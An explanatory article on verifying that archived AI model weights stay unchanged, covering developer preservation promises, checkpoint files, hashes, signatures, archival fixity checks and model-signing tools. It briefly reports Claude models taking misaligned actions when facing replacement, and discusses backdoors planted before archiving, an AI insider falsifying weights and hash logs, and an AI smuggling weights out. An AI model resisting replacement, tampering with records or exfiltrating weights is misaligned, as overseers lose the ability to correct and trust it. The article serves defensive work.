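# Integrity verification and tamper evidence for AI model weights in long-term storage

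## What is stored when a model is retired, and what can go wrong with it

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and they largely determine how it behaves. A developer that retires a model stops offering it to users but can keep the weights in storage and run them again later. Integrity verification means showing that the weights have not changed since they were stored. Tamper evidence is narrower and means that a deliberate change leaves a trace someone can find.

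Suppose a company revives a model after thirty years, and a researcher asks how anyone knows it is the same model. The staff who archived it have left, the company has moved its data across several generations of hardware, and many people and AI agents have had access to the storage. The company can produce a file with the right name, but that is little evidence that the model is unchanged. An archivist would ask for a record of regular checks, and a software security engineer would ask for a signature. An outside auditor would want evidence that doesn't require trusting the company, while some AI researchers would prefer to test the running model. All of them need to know what a stored model consists of and how it can change.

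### What developers have promised

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the fullest promise so far in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025). It undertook to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least the lifetime of the company. It gave four reasons. In tests, some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement will make this less likely. Some users value the character of a particular model. Researchers still have much to learn from old models. The fourth reason, which Anthropic considers the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects. Anthropic retires models because the cost of serving them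 grows roughly in line with their number. Keeping the weights is far cheaper, and the company called its promise "a small and low-cost first step".

Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, published in February 2026, describes the first retirement to go through the full process under the company's new commitments. Anthropic retired Opus 3 on January 5 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request, and gave it a newsletter. It did not commit to doing the same for later models. Usually, public access ends and the weights stay inside the company, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* describes. By late November 2026, Anthropic's developer page *Model deprecations* listed six recently retired models, including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and stated that the company hoped to make past models public again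 at some point.

Anthropic also restated the promise in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and character it wants its models to have, but with two changes. It now allows for exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights, and says that it will try to find a way to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist. The second change partly answers a criticism that Mowshowitz took up in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that a promise for the lifetime of the company makes the models' survival depend on the company's. Mowshowitz suggested a commitment that others could take over custody. Such a handover would make verification more pressing, because the new custodian would need to check that the files it received were the ones Anthropic had stored.

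Neither the November commitment nor the Opus 3 update gives the details needed to check later that an archived model is unchanged. Anthropic did not publish a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) for any archived model or say whether it records one. It also did not specify the file format, the number of copies or where it keeps them, and it offered no role to outside checkers. Outsiders can't easily estimate the number of copies, since Amazon and Google run some Claude models on their own platforms and set their own retirement dates. Anthropic may well have careful internal procedures for all of this, and its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 covers how it protects model weights, according to the company's summary. But a company can protect a file well and still be unable to show outsiders that it is unchanged.

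Comparable promises from other developers are hard to find. The closest from OpenAI is a social media post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, which TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* reproduces. When GPT-4 left ChatGPT in spring 2025, Altman wrote that the company would keep its weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians. The post covers only one model and, if he meant this literally, describes a single copy. OpenAI's published retirement policy for developers covers notice periods and shutdown dates but does not mention what happens to the weights. It does offer some customers the possibility of dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, so OpenAI evidently keeps some weights for a time. The notice in which OpenAI (2026) announced the end of GPT-4o in ChatGPT does not mention the weights either.

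量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, describes how the demands of the campaign to save GPT-4o shrank. Campaigners first asked for the model back. By July 2026, a coalition was asking OpenAI to publish the weights or, failing that, to promise publicly not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October.

Some developers have published their models' weights. According to *Open Source GPT-4o*, a petition for the release of GPT-4o, xAI released Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok-2.5 in August 2025. Publishing weights does not oblige a developer to keep them, but it gives other people copies, so a developer that later alters its own copy risks someone comparing it with a published one.

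The GPT-4o campaign also shows that "the same model" is ambiguous, because OpenAI gave the name GPT-4o to several versions. It offered developers versions dated May, August and November 2024, and the coalition wants one from March 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. Anthropic's identifiers, such as "claude-opus-4-20250514", are more exact because they include a date, but a model's owner can still attach a dated name to any file. Verification therefore has to start from the contents of one particular file or set of files.

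### What a checkpoint contains

Engineers call that set of files a checkpoint. Nearly all of its data is in tensors, which are rectangular arrays of numbers. A tensor with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns holds about 268 million weights, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of tensors. A header or index lists each tensor's name, shape, position and number format.

A wrong number format in the header can ruin a model even if every bit of its weights is intact. Large models commonly use 16 bits for each weight, and two formats, float16 and bfloat16, are common. Both use one bit for the sign. Float16 uses 5 bits for the exponent, which sets the scale of the number, and 10 for the digits. Bfloat16 uses 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the digits, which gives it a wider range but less precision. For example, the bits 0011111100000000 represent 0.5 in bfloat16 and 1.75 in float16.

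The effect of a change also depends on which bit it affects. Flipping the last bit of a bfloat16 weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, which probably nobody will ever notice. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to roughly 1.7 × 10^38, and a single weight that large can wreck the model's output.

Several small files accompany the tensors:

- **Configuration.** This file gives the number of layers, their width and the other settings that a program needs to put the tensors together in the right order.
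- **Tokenizer.** A language model works on numbered pieces of text called tokens, and the tokenizer holds the list of pieces with their numbers. If two entries trade places, the model receives one word wherever the user typed the other.
- **Chat template.** This is a short script that arranges a conversation into the layout the model saw in training, with markers for the start and end of each turn. Anyone who can edit it can slip a standing instruction into every conversation without touching a weight.

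Supporting files such as the tokenizer and configuration take up only megabytes, a tiny share of the total, but a custodian who hashed only the tensors would miss a change to any of them. A promise to preserve "weights", read literally, does not cover these files either. Anthropic's stated aim of being able to make past models available again does cover them, because the company could not do that without the tokenizer and configuration.

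Checkpoints usually don't include the other things that shaped a model's behaviour in service, such as the software that ran it, the developer's standing instructions to it, and any filters on its inputs and outputs. A developer needs the state of the training process only to resume training. In a common set-up, storing this state adds about twelve bytes per weight, several times the size of the weights.

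The running example is a model with one trillion weights stored at two bytes each. Its tensors take up 2 × 10^12 bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB), which is 1.6 × 10^13 bits and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Developers usually split a checkpoint this large into pieces called shards, and the example has 400 shards of 5 gigabytes each. Verifying that the archive is bit-identical to the original means establishing that none of those 16 trillion bits has changed. Whether a converted or compressed copy could also fulfill a promise to preserve the model is a separate dispute.

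### Checksums and hashes

A custodian can compute a short value from the file on the day of archiving, keep it, and compare it with a value computed later, when the original is no longer available for comparison. The simplest such value is a checksum. For example, in a file of three bytes, the values 12, 200 and 77 add up to 289, and the remainder after division by 256 gives a checksum of 33. If decay turns the 77 into 78, the checksum becomes 34 and the damage shows. But if one byte goes up by one and another goes down by one, the checksum stays at 33 and the damage goes undetected.

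CRC-32, a widely used checksum, produces a 32-bit value and misses a random corruption only about once in four billion cases. It is useless against an adversary, because anyone who alters a file can calculate four extra bytes that restore the original checksum.

A cryptographic hash function prevents that. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, normally written as 64 hexadecimal characters. In the standard encoding of text, the words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit, but the SHA-256 hash of the first begins 2cf24dba and that of the second begins 185f8db3. The hashes don't show how similar the inputs were, and there is no known way to make a file match a chosen hash that is faster than trial and error. The hash of the 2 TB example is also only 32 bytes, and a machine that reads and hashes one gigabyte per second needs a little over half an hour to compute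 it.

In practice, a custodian hashes each file in the checkpoint separately and lists the files and their hashes in a manifest. A mismatch then narrows the problem to one file, such as a 5-gigabyte shard. A single hash of the manifest covers the whole checkpoint, including the tokenizer and template. The manifest's hash from the day of archiving is the reference hash.

A hash function can fail in two ways, which differ in who could exploit them. A collision is any pair of different files with the same hash, and exploiting one requires an attacker who can choose both files. To find a second preimage, the attacker starts from a given file and looks for a different one with the same hash, which is harder. Similarly, in a group of 23 people the odds are better than even that two share a birthday, but it takes 253 other people to give the same odds that one of them shares yours. For an ideal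 256-bit hash, finding a collision takes about 2^128 attempts and finding a second preimage takes about 2^256.

Someone who breaks into the archive ten years after a model was stored must match a fixed reference hash, which requires a second preimage, a different file with the same hash. Someone who prepares the checkpoint before archiving needs only a collision, which is any pair of different files with the same hash. They could construct a clean version and one with a backdoor (a hidden change that makes the model misbehave when a chosen trigger appears), submit the clean one for hashing, and swap the files later. Collisions can be much easier to find than second preimages. Researchers produced collisions for the older hash function MD5 in 2004, and a laptop can now make one in seconds, but in the two decades after that first result nobody published a practical way to find a second preimage.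 An archive with MD5 hashes from the 1990s is therefore safer than the function's reputation suggests, provided that whoever prepared the files was honest.

### Signatures and Merkle trees

A hash can show that a file matches a record, but not who made the record. A digital signature also shows who made it, using a pair of keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that the signer publishes. RSA, one of the older signature schemes, works even with tiny numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the secret key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the file's hash. If the file has changed and now hashes to 5, the check fails.

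To forge a signature for the changed file, an attacker needs the secret 7, which is easy to work out here because 33 is 3 times 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no published method can factor with today's machines. Anyone who checks a signature must also have the right public key, obtained from somewhere the attacker does not control. If the public key is stored in the same folder as the model, an attacker can replace the model, the signature and the key together.

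A Merkle tree lets someone verify one part of a large checkpoint without access to the rest. For a checkpoint of four shards, A, B, C and D, the custodian hashes each shard, then hashes the hashes of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and finally hashes those two results into a single value, the root. Any change to any shard changes the root. If an outsider who holds only the root wants to check shard C, the custodian supplies C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The outsider hashes C, hashes the result together with the hash of D, hashes that together with the combined hash of A and B, and checks whether the final value matches the root.

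The saving grows with the size of the checkpoint. Splitting the 2 TB example into two million one-megabyte blocks gives a tree with 21 levels above the blocks. To prove that one block belongs to the model, the custodian sends that block along with 21 hashes totaling 672 bytes. With a single hash of the whole checkpoint, the outsider would have to read all 2 TB. Transparency logs use the same structure to let anyone detect when an entry in a public list has been deleted or rewritten.

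### Four causes of change

Stored weights can change for four reasons. The first is decay. Magnetic and electronic media lose bits, and controllers and cables introduce errors. Storage systems correct most of these errors, but some go undetected, and field studies have measured how often this silent corruption occurs. The second is operator error, such as overwriting a shard, interrupting a copy, or running a conversion script on the archive instead of on a working copy. Third, an outside attacker may break in and alter the weights, for instance to plant a backdoor that will become active when the company revives the model. Fourth, an insider, meaning a person or an AI agent with legitimate access to the custodian's systems, may alter them.

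A hash stored beside the file detects decay and most operator errors, because neither will change both the file and the hash so that they still match. But an attacker who can write to the folder can alter the file and update the hash to match with one command, and the next routine check will pass. A signature stops this attacker as long as the secret key is kept out of reach, for example on a separate device. It is much weaker against an insider who can use the key or ask the signing system to sign a "corrected" version. Evidence against an insider has to be kept where the insider cannot rewrite it, such as in a public log, with a timestamping service, or in the files of several outsiders who received the reference hash on the day of archiving.

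| Cause of change | Hash stored beside the file | Signature, with the secret key held elsewhere | Reference hash on record outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Operator error after archiving | Detects it, unless a script also refreshes the hash | Detects it, unless someone signs the result | Detects it |
| Outside attacker | No protection | Detects the change, unless the attacker also gets the key | Detects it |
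| Insider | No protection | No protection if the insider can sign | Detects any change made after the hash went on record |

These tools only detect changes to the stored files. If the check on shard 217 fails, the custodian knows the shard is damaged but needs an intact copy from elsewhere to repair it. The tools also can't detect theft, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Theft concerns some critics of preservation. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* quotes the mathematician Olle Häggström, who worries that keeping the weights of a model with extremely dangerous capabilities may be reckless, since outsiders might steal them or an AI might smuggle them out.

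The hardest case is a file that is already wrong when its reference hash is recorded. If an insider plants a backdoor before archiving, or an engineer archives the wrong version, the hash, the signature and the public log entry will all match the wrong file, so later checks against them will not detect the problem.

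## The archivists' view: check regularly and repair from another copy

Libraries, archives and scientific laboratories have kept digital files through several generations of hardware, and they have a settled routine for doing it. They hash every file, read the files and hash them again at intervals, compare the results with the recorded hashes, and replace any damaged file from another copy. Their term for a file staying unchanged is fixity. On this view, a model's weights are large files like any other and need no special treatment.

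Wheatley (2022), in *A Risk Driven Approach to Bitstream Preservation*, a guidance note for the Digital Preservation Coalition, reports that practitioners have often named human error as the biggest threat to digital content, though he calls the evidence anecdotal. One of his examples is the software company GitLab, where in 2017 someone deleted the wrong directory and the backups then failed. A tested second copy would have helped GitLab where a signature would not.

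The routine also works at a scale far beyond any model archive. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, uses it on an archive about 90,000 times the size of the 2 TB example. It needs no new cryptography, only a hash function, a list of files and a schedule. A custodian who had lost all of today's software could rewrite the checking program from the published definition of SHA-256.

Weights are easier to look after than most collections. Nobody has a good reason to edit an archived checkpoint, so any mismatch is a fault. In a library, where staff correct and replace files all the time, a mismatch may only mean that someone forgot to update the record. Weights also involve fewer files, a little over 400 in the example, compared with 19 million in the University of Illinois's digital repository.

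### A fixity programme step by step

The standard guidance on when to check and where to keep the hashes comes from De Stefano, Fleischhauer and colleagues (2014), in *Checking Your Digital Content*. They wrote it for the National Digital Stewardship Alliance (NDSA), a largely American consortium of libraries, archives, companies and government agencies. For the 2 TB example, a programme along these lines would run as follows:

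1. **Hash at creation.** The engineers who finish the model hash all 400 shards and the supporting files before they move them anywhere.
2. **Compare at ingest.** Ingest is the archivists' word for taking files into the archive. The archive's staff compute the hashes again from the files they received and compare them with the engineers' list, which catches an interrupted or garbled transfer.
3. **Store the hashes apart from the data.** A copy beside the files is convenient because it travels with them, but whoever overwrites a file may overwrite that copy too. APTrust (2024), a preservation service for American universities, therefore keeps its authoritative hashes in a separate database.
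4. **Re-read on a schedule.** A program reads every byte of every copy and computes fresh hashes.
5. **Compare.** If shard 217 does not match, the staff run the check again, because the fault may lie in a cable or in the checking machine's memory.
6. **Repair.** They find a copy of shard 217 that does match, write it over the damaged one, and hash the result. De Stefano and colleagues advise testing this step before anyone needs it.
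7. **Log the event.** The log records the file, the date, the outcome and the person or program responsible. It has to include the checks that passed, since a researcher asking about a revived model thirty years later will want to see an unbroken series of them.

Archivists have standard formats for the list in step 1 and the log in step 7. The usual format for the list is BagIt, a set of rules for packaging files with their hashes. A "bag" is a folder with the preserved files in a subfolder called "data". Next to that subfolder, a plain-text manifest lists each file's hash and path, such as "data/shard-217". A second list, the tag manifest, holds the hashes of the manifest and the bag's other descriptive files. Checking software first tests whether the bag is complete, meaning that every listed file is present and there are no unlisted ones. This takes moments and would expose a missing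 shard. It then tests whether the bag is valid, meaning that every hash matches, which requires reading all 2 TB. The tag manifest can't contain its own hash, so the custodian has to keep that hash elsewhere.

PREMIS is a vocabulary for recording what has happened to a file. It has separate, linked records for objects, events and agents (the people or programs that act). For a check on shard 217, the object record would hold the hash and the name of the hash function, the event record would hold the time and outcome, and the agent record would identify the checking program. De Stefano and colleagues quote the PREMIS definition of fixity information, which concerns whether anyone has altered an object "in an undocumented or unauthorized way". A documented change is therefore acceptable. If a custodian converts a checkpoint to a new file format, the event record accounts for the new hash.

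### Levels and audits

An archive can measure its programme against NDSA's *Levels of Digital Preservation* (2026), a table of recommendations in four steps. The latest revision, from March 2026, concentrates on environmental sustainability. In the NDSA version of 2019, two rows of the table bear on integrity:

| Level | Integrity | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify the hashes that came with the files, or create them | Decide which people and programs may read, write, move and delete files |
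| 2 | Verify hashes when moving or copying files; keep a backup of the hashes in a separate place | Document these permissions and apply them |
| 3 | Verify hashes at fixed intervals; document the outcomes; audit on demand | Log which person or program did what |
| 4 | Verify hashes after specific events; repair or replace damaged files | Review the logs periodically |

A company that hashes its weights carefully when it archives them, and never reads them again, gets no further than level 2 for integrity.

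The levels are for self-assessment. ISO 16363 is the international standard for auditing digital repositories, and several of its criteria address the same topics. Criterion 5.1.1.3 requires effective ways to detect corruption or loss, and a sub-criterion requires the repository to report every incident to its administration and to repair or replace the data. Criterion 5.1.1.5 requires a defined process for moving data to new hardware, including a check that the copying worked. Criterion 5.1.2 requires the repository to manage the number and location of its copies. None of these prescribes a checking interval or a particular hash function. Auditors look for written procedures, error reports and logs.

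Criterion 4.2.9, reproduced in APTrust's *4.2.9 Independent mechanism for verifying the integrity of the content*, requires an independent way to verify the collection as a whole. The standard's example is a register of acquisitions kept separately from the catalogue. Hash checking can only test files that appear on a list, so if someone deleted a retired model along with its manifest, every remaining check would still pass. A list of all retired models, kept by a different department, would show that one was missing. APTrust also logs each check as a PREMIS event, which users can look up.

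### CERN's tape archive

In about 2017, CERN compared its tape archive with ISO 16363 and described its practice in detail. The archive held more than 185 petabytes, some of it forty years old, and CERN meant to keep most of it forever.

Its archive software, CASTOR, computes a checksum for each file at creation and stores it separately from the data. It checks the file against that checksum whenever someone recalls or moves it. The physicists are also supposed to compute a checksum before they upload a file, so that CASTOR can detect damage during the upload. Since 2015 CASTOR has added a four-byte code to every block of data it sends to tape. The tape drive recomputes the code when the block arrives and again after writing it, and CASTOR can resend the block immediately if there is an error.

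The file checksum, Adler-32, keeps two running totals. The first starts at 1 and adds each byte in turn, and the second adds up the successive values of the first. For the bytes 12, 200 and 77, the first total goes 13, 213, 290, and the second ends at 516. If the bytes become 13, 199 and 77, the first total still ends at 290, but the second ends at 517, so Adler-32 catches an error that a simple sum of the bytes would miss. CERN chose Adler-32 to catch accidental errors. It is fast, which matters with 185 petabytes, but like CRC-32 it gives no protection against deliberate changes.

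Users read back only about 20% of what CERN writes to tape, so checking files only on request would leave most of the archive unexamined. CERN's CASTOR system therefore also verifies tapes without waiting for a request. It reads a whole tape when the tape fills up, and again whenever the tape has not been mounted for a long time. A quicker check takes two or three minutes and covers the first ten files, the last ten, and ten more at random. CASTOR runs it right after writing to a tape and on any tape it has not scanned for 60 days. CERN usually verifies a tape on a different drive from the one that wrote it, which can also reveal a drive that writes tapes no other drive can read.

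Every three to five years, CERN moves its whole archive to newer tape technology, reading all the data, writing it to the new tapes, and reading it again to verify it. At that pace, a model stored for thirty years would go through six to ten migrations. Each migration can introduce errors, so CERN plans for verification from the start and budgets for the extra drives and time.

Repair at CERN is less thorough than detection, because CERN keeps only one copy of each file on tape by default. Laboratories elsewhere hold copies of the data from its main collider, and experiments can ask for a second copy in another CERN building. If a file has no second copy, a check may find the damage too late to recover the data. CERN has had significant losses, including one in 2010 that affected the ALICE experiment. An AI developer with a single copy of a model would face the same risk, however often it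 checked that copy.

### What the checks find

NDSA has surveyed fixity practice three times. In *2017 Fixity Survey Report*, Barsness, Collie and colleagues (2018) analysed 89 complete responses, nearly half of them from universities and their libraries. About 84% of respondents used fixity information. Of the 74 who answered the questions about scope, 55 regularly checked all of their content and 9 checked samples. There was no common interval, and more than half of those asked about timing chose "other", most often explaining that their intervals varied, or that they checked on migration or continuously. One respondent checked its busiest drives monthly and its main repository, which took more than a week to read, quarterly. In an earlier survey of 56 organisations, published by the Library of Congress (2012), 43% checked on a fixed schedule.

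The 2021 survey was the first to include a question about how often checks failed, according to Mitcham (2021), who worked on it. Nearly 27% of the 116 respondents had never seen a failure, and nearly 11% saw several a year (NDSA, 2021). The most common cause was an interrupted network transfer. The 2025 survey, published in April 2026, had similar results. Of the 89 organisations that gave complete responses, 94% used fixity information. A quarter had never had a fixity error, and the most common errors were corrupted data and interrupted transfers. The frequency of checks still varied widely.

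These numbers are counts of organisations, not a failure rate for stored data. A 40-petabyte archive counts the same as a very small one, and an organisation that rarely checks will rarely see a failure. Wheatley adds that only some of the failures in the 2021 survey involved preservation storage and that many were probably small. Still, a custodian who runs checks for decades should expect some of them to fail.

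Individual cases suggest that many failures start with people and their software. In 2015, APTrust deleted what it thought were duplicates and accidentally removed the current version of some files, leaving only an outdated one. Scheduled checks exposed the mistake a few weeks later. The Library of Congress traced mismatches in one collection to a system that updated files properly but did not record the new hashes. Rimkus (2025), in *File Fixity in the Cloud*, describes a check of the whole repository at the University of Illinois that found 1,600 mismatches, all caused by a fault in how the library's software generated hashes for replaced files. The check detected no storage errors.

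### How often to check

Frequent checks shorten the time a damaged copy goes unnoticed. If damage occurs at a random moment, a yearly check leaves it undetected for six months on average, and a monthly check for about two weeks. During that time a second fault can destroy the copy needed for the repair, so checking more often lowers the chance of permanent loss.

A model does not take long to read. A hard drive that reads 250 megabytes per second can read 2 TB in about 2 hours and 13 minutes, and a modern tape drive at 400 megabytes per second needs about 83 minutes. Checking three copies on hard drives every month would take 80 hours of drive time a year. Cloud storage can be much slower. APTrust has seen a single 1 TB file take more than 24 hours to read on some rented machines, and at that speed the 2 TB model would take over two days. But the model is split into 400 shards, so twenty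 machines could share the work and finish in under three hours.

Checking a sample of shards is faster than checking all of them but less likely to find damage. Suppose the custodian copied CERN's quick check and read 30 of the 400 shards, which would take ten minutes. If 20 random shards were damaged, the check would find at least one of them about 80% of the time, but if only one were damaged, the check would find it 7.5% of the time. Sampling is therefore useful mainly for noticing problems that damage many shards, such as a failing drive. A full check takes a little over two hours, so a model's custodian has little reason to rely on a sample.

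Archivists have several arguments against frequent checks, most of which depend on size. One is that reading tape wears it out. Barsness and colleagues quote an NDSA warning that monthly checks of several tape copies could quickly use up the number of reads a tape can withstand. CERN retires a cartridge after 5,000 mounts, which monthly checks alone would take four centuries to reach. Mount counts understate the wear because a full read runs the tape past the heads many times, but a 2 TB model fills only part of a modern cartridge, so reading it takes fewer passes.

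The cost of checking depends heavily on the method. APTrust checks almost 200 TB every 90 days for less than $30 a month, using a small program that runs close to the storage and discards the data as soon as it is hashed. At that rate, one check of the 2 TB example would cost under a dollar. Rimkus compared three ways of checking the Illinois repository, now about 300 TB, and estimated costs from $1,700 for a custom program to $30,000 for reusing the existing ingest software. Even the highest estimate comes to about $200 for 2 TB. Regular checks would be harder for a developer that saved money by putting old weights in the cheapest kinds of cloud storage, where data is slow and sometimes expensive to retrieve. APTrust does not check the roughly 130 TB that it keeps only in such storage.

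Some archivists also object to the energy that checks use. In *Rethinking Fixity in the Midst of its Costs*, Sanchez (2024) asks whether anyone validates checksums as often as the guidance recommends, and points to the burden on staff and the environment. She gives the example of the Smithsonian, which validated its whole collection of more than 30 million items for the first time in 2021–22. Mitcham noted that environmental impact was not a key factor for many respondents to the 2021 fixity survey, but in 2023 NDSA found that 52% of organisations considered it when planning storage. Checking one model would use very little energy, less than half a kilowatt-hour on a server drawing 200 watts.

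The hardest disagreement is over whether to rely on a cloud provider's own checks. Providers keep several copies of each file and repair damage automatically. Wheatley describes how practice varies in Britain. The Wellcome Library reads files back after uploading them and then trusts its two providers, while the National Library of Scotland runs full or sampled checks of its own. The UK's National Archives keeps an extra copy on its own premises. Illinois checks new material twice in the first two years and then samples. Wheatley concludes that repeating a provider's full checks is probably unnecessary, since the industry is vast and reports of decay are rare, but says that archivists have not yet agreed how far to trust providers. *Collaborative Good Practices for Digital Preservation in the Cloud*, a set of workshop notes edited by Tallman, Ruffner and colleagues (2025), still lists the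 question as open.

APTrust's answer is the most useful one for weights. A provider can promise to return exactly what the customer last stored, but it can't tell whether that is what the customer meant to keep. If a conversion script overwrites shard 217, the provider will preserve the overwritten version in every copy. Only checking the shard against the custodian's own reference hash will reveal the mistake. A provider's durability also doesn't protect against losing the account. In 2024 the Australian pension fund UniSuper lost both of its copies in Google's cloud when its subscription was deleted, and recovered most of its data from a third copy with another company. So a custodian might reasonably leave checking for decay to the provider, but should check the weights against its own hashes after every transfer and at intervals afterwards.

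### The keeper of the hashes

All of this assumes that whoever keeps the reference hashes is honest. Archivists' choice of hash function shows that they have worried much more about accidents than about attackers. MD5, which detects accidental corruption well but has known collisions, was the most common function in both the 2017 and 2021 surveys.

Suppose an insider can write to one copy of the model and to the database of reference hashes. They alter shard 217 in that copy and replace its reference hash with the new one. At the next check, the altered copy matches the database and the two good copies do not. An automatic repair program would then overwrite both good copies with the altered one and log two successful repairs. If someone reads the log, they might wonder why two copies failed on the same day.

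Archivists try to make sure that no single person can tamper with every copy. The first version of the NDSA levels, from 2013, required at level 4 that no one person have write access to all copies. The 2019 version omits this rule and relies on permissions, logs and reviews. Wheatley recommends giving staff the least access they need, keeping copies under different management, holding one copy offline, and having outsiders audit the procedures. After its accident in 2015, APTrust restricted its administrators' power to delete files and began requiring the depositor's approval for every deletion.

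Separation of duties makes tampering harder because an insider needs an accomplice or a second set of credentials. It works less well if one administrator, or one AI agent with broad permissions, can act in several roles. An audit against ISO 16363 mostly examines procedures and records that the custodian supplies, so it might not expose people who falsified both the files and the log.

Libraries have a further protection that an AI developer lacks. APTrust regularly sends randomly chosen items back to the universities that deposited them, so that the universities can check the contents. A university that kept its own hashes could detect if APTrust had made an error or lied. When a developer archives its own model, it is both depositor and custodian, and nobody else has a hash to compare.

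## The software security view: sign every file of the model

Software companies have long faced attackers who alter a program on its way to the user, so they sign what they publish. Engineers who apply this practice to AI models accept the archivists' routine of hashing and re-reading files, but they also want the list of hashes signed. Anyone who can rewrite the list can make it match an altered file, and a signature shows who vouched for the list.

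*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), argues for signing every file of a model and treats each signature as a claim with a named author. The simplest claim has the form "this model has this hash, according to A". A can also sign claims about how the model was made or how it scored on a test. If a claim is false, the signature identifies A as its source. The person checking first decides whether to trust A, then checks the signature.

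Google (2023) gave the example of PoisonGPT, an open model that researchers altered to state a falsehood and uploaded under a name similar to the original developer's. If developers routinely signed their models, an altered copy would either fail verification or carry a signature traceable to whoever altered it.

In an archive, the same company makes the model and uses it decades later. For example, the staff who finish a model in 2026 sign it, and their successors in 2056 check the signature before they run it.

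### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The most developed tool for this comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), working with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. It released version 1.0 in April 2025 and published the file format as a specification in June, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. OMS accepts models of any size and in any file format. For the 2 TB example, it would work as follows:

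1. **Hash.** The tool computes a hash of each of the 400 shards and of every supporting file. It can hash several files at once.
2. **Build the manifest.** It lists the path and hash of each file.
3. **Sign.** The signer makes one signature over the whole manifest.
4. **Store the bundle.** The manifest, the signature and the material needed to check it go into one small file, the bundle, which sits beside the model and leaves the model's own files untouched.
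5. **Verify.** Years later, the tool checks the signature on the manifest, hashes all the files again and compares the results with the list.

In step 5, the person verifying must supply the public key or the name of the signer they expect. The tool has no default, so it does not accept whatever key came with the model.

Signing each file separately would be simpler but weaker. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then mix files from different signed versions. Someone could combine the tokenizer from one version with the weights from another, and every signature would still be valid even though the two files had never been used together.

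### A three-file example

Suppose a model consists of three tiny text files, each holding a single word in place of real data. Its manifest would contain these names and hashes, shortened here to eight characters:

| File | Entire contents | SHA-256 hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| config | abc | ba7816bf |
| tokenizer | test | 9f86d081 |
| weights | hello | 2cf24dba |

An attacker changes one byte of the weights file, so that "hello" becomes "Hello". The signature on the manifest is still valid because the manifest has not changed. But the weights file now hashes to 185f8db3 and the manifest lists 2cf24dba, so verification fails.

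If the attacker also edits the manifest to list 185f8db3, all three hashes match, but the manifest's signature is no longer valid. The attacker can sign the edited manifest with a new key pair, but this deceives only someone who accepts the attacker's public key as the developer's.

Deleting a file also makes verification fail, as Red Hat demonstrated by signing a small IBM model and then removing its configuration file. Adding a file normally causes a failure too, but Sigstore's release notes, *Releases*, list an option to ignore files that are not in the manifest. A custodian should leave that option off, since an extra file can affect how a model loads.

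### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets signers choose how to prove their identity. The simplest method is a bare key pair, but the verifier must then learn from another source whose key it is. A certificate adds a certificate authority's signed statement that the key belongs to a named organisation. With either method, the signer must keep the private key secret for as long as anyone trusts it.

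Sigstore, a free public signing service, removes the need for a long-lived signing key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process. The engineer or training system logs in with an existing identity, such as a Google or GitHub account. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties that identity to a new key and is valid just long enough to sign one model. The tool signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log. The bundle includes proof of the log entry, so people can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

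A developer with secret weights could also use this process, because the log receives the signature and certificate but not the model. Verification decades later would also depend on someone knowing which identity to expect. A signature made under a team's email address in 2026 would prove little in 2056 if nobody knew which team had used that address.

### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then check them with the OpenSSF tool. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, though IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. Red Hat offers a preview of its own version of the tool (Red Hat's *Model Transparency*). This version can also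 sign models packaged as container images, the standard bundles for shipping server software.

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) labels the tool "Alpha", and that version, released in October 2025, was still the latest in May 2026. Version 1.0 had a serious bug: its command-line program reported failed verifications as passed. The developers fixed this in the next release, but if an archive ran version 1.0, the passes in its log are not evidence that its files were intact.

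Signing models has also become more common than checking the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, found that producers sign their models, but operators still have to set up the check by hand when they load one. Red Hat ships one tool that automates it. For a revived model, this check matters most, and a custodian would have to require that the model pass it before starting.

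These companies all sign models they distribute. A custodian could sign private weights with the same software, but outsiders would benefit little unless the custodian published the manifest's hash or the signature.

### A proposed chain from training data to answers

OMS signs a model at one moment. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing every stage of a model's life. Raza Sharif, of the British company CyberSecAI, submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it lapses after six months unless a new version replaces it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) lists the second version, dated August 26, 2026, as an individual submission, so it is one person's proposal and not an IETF standard.

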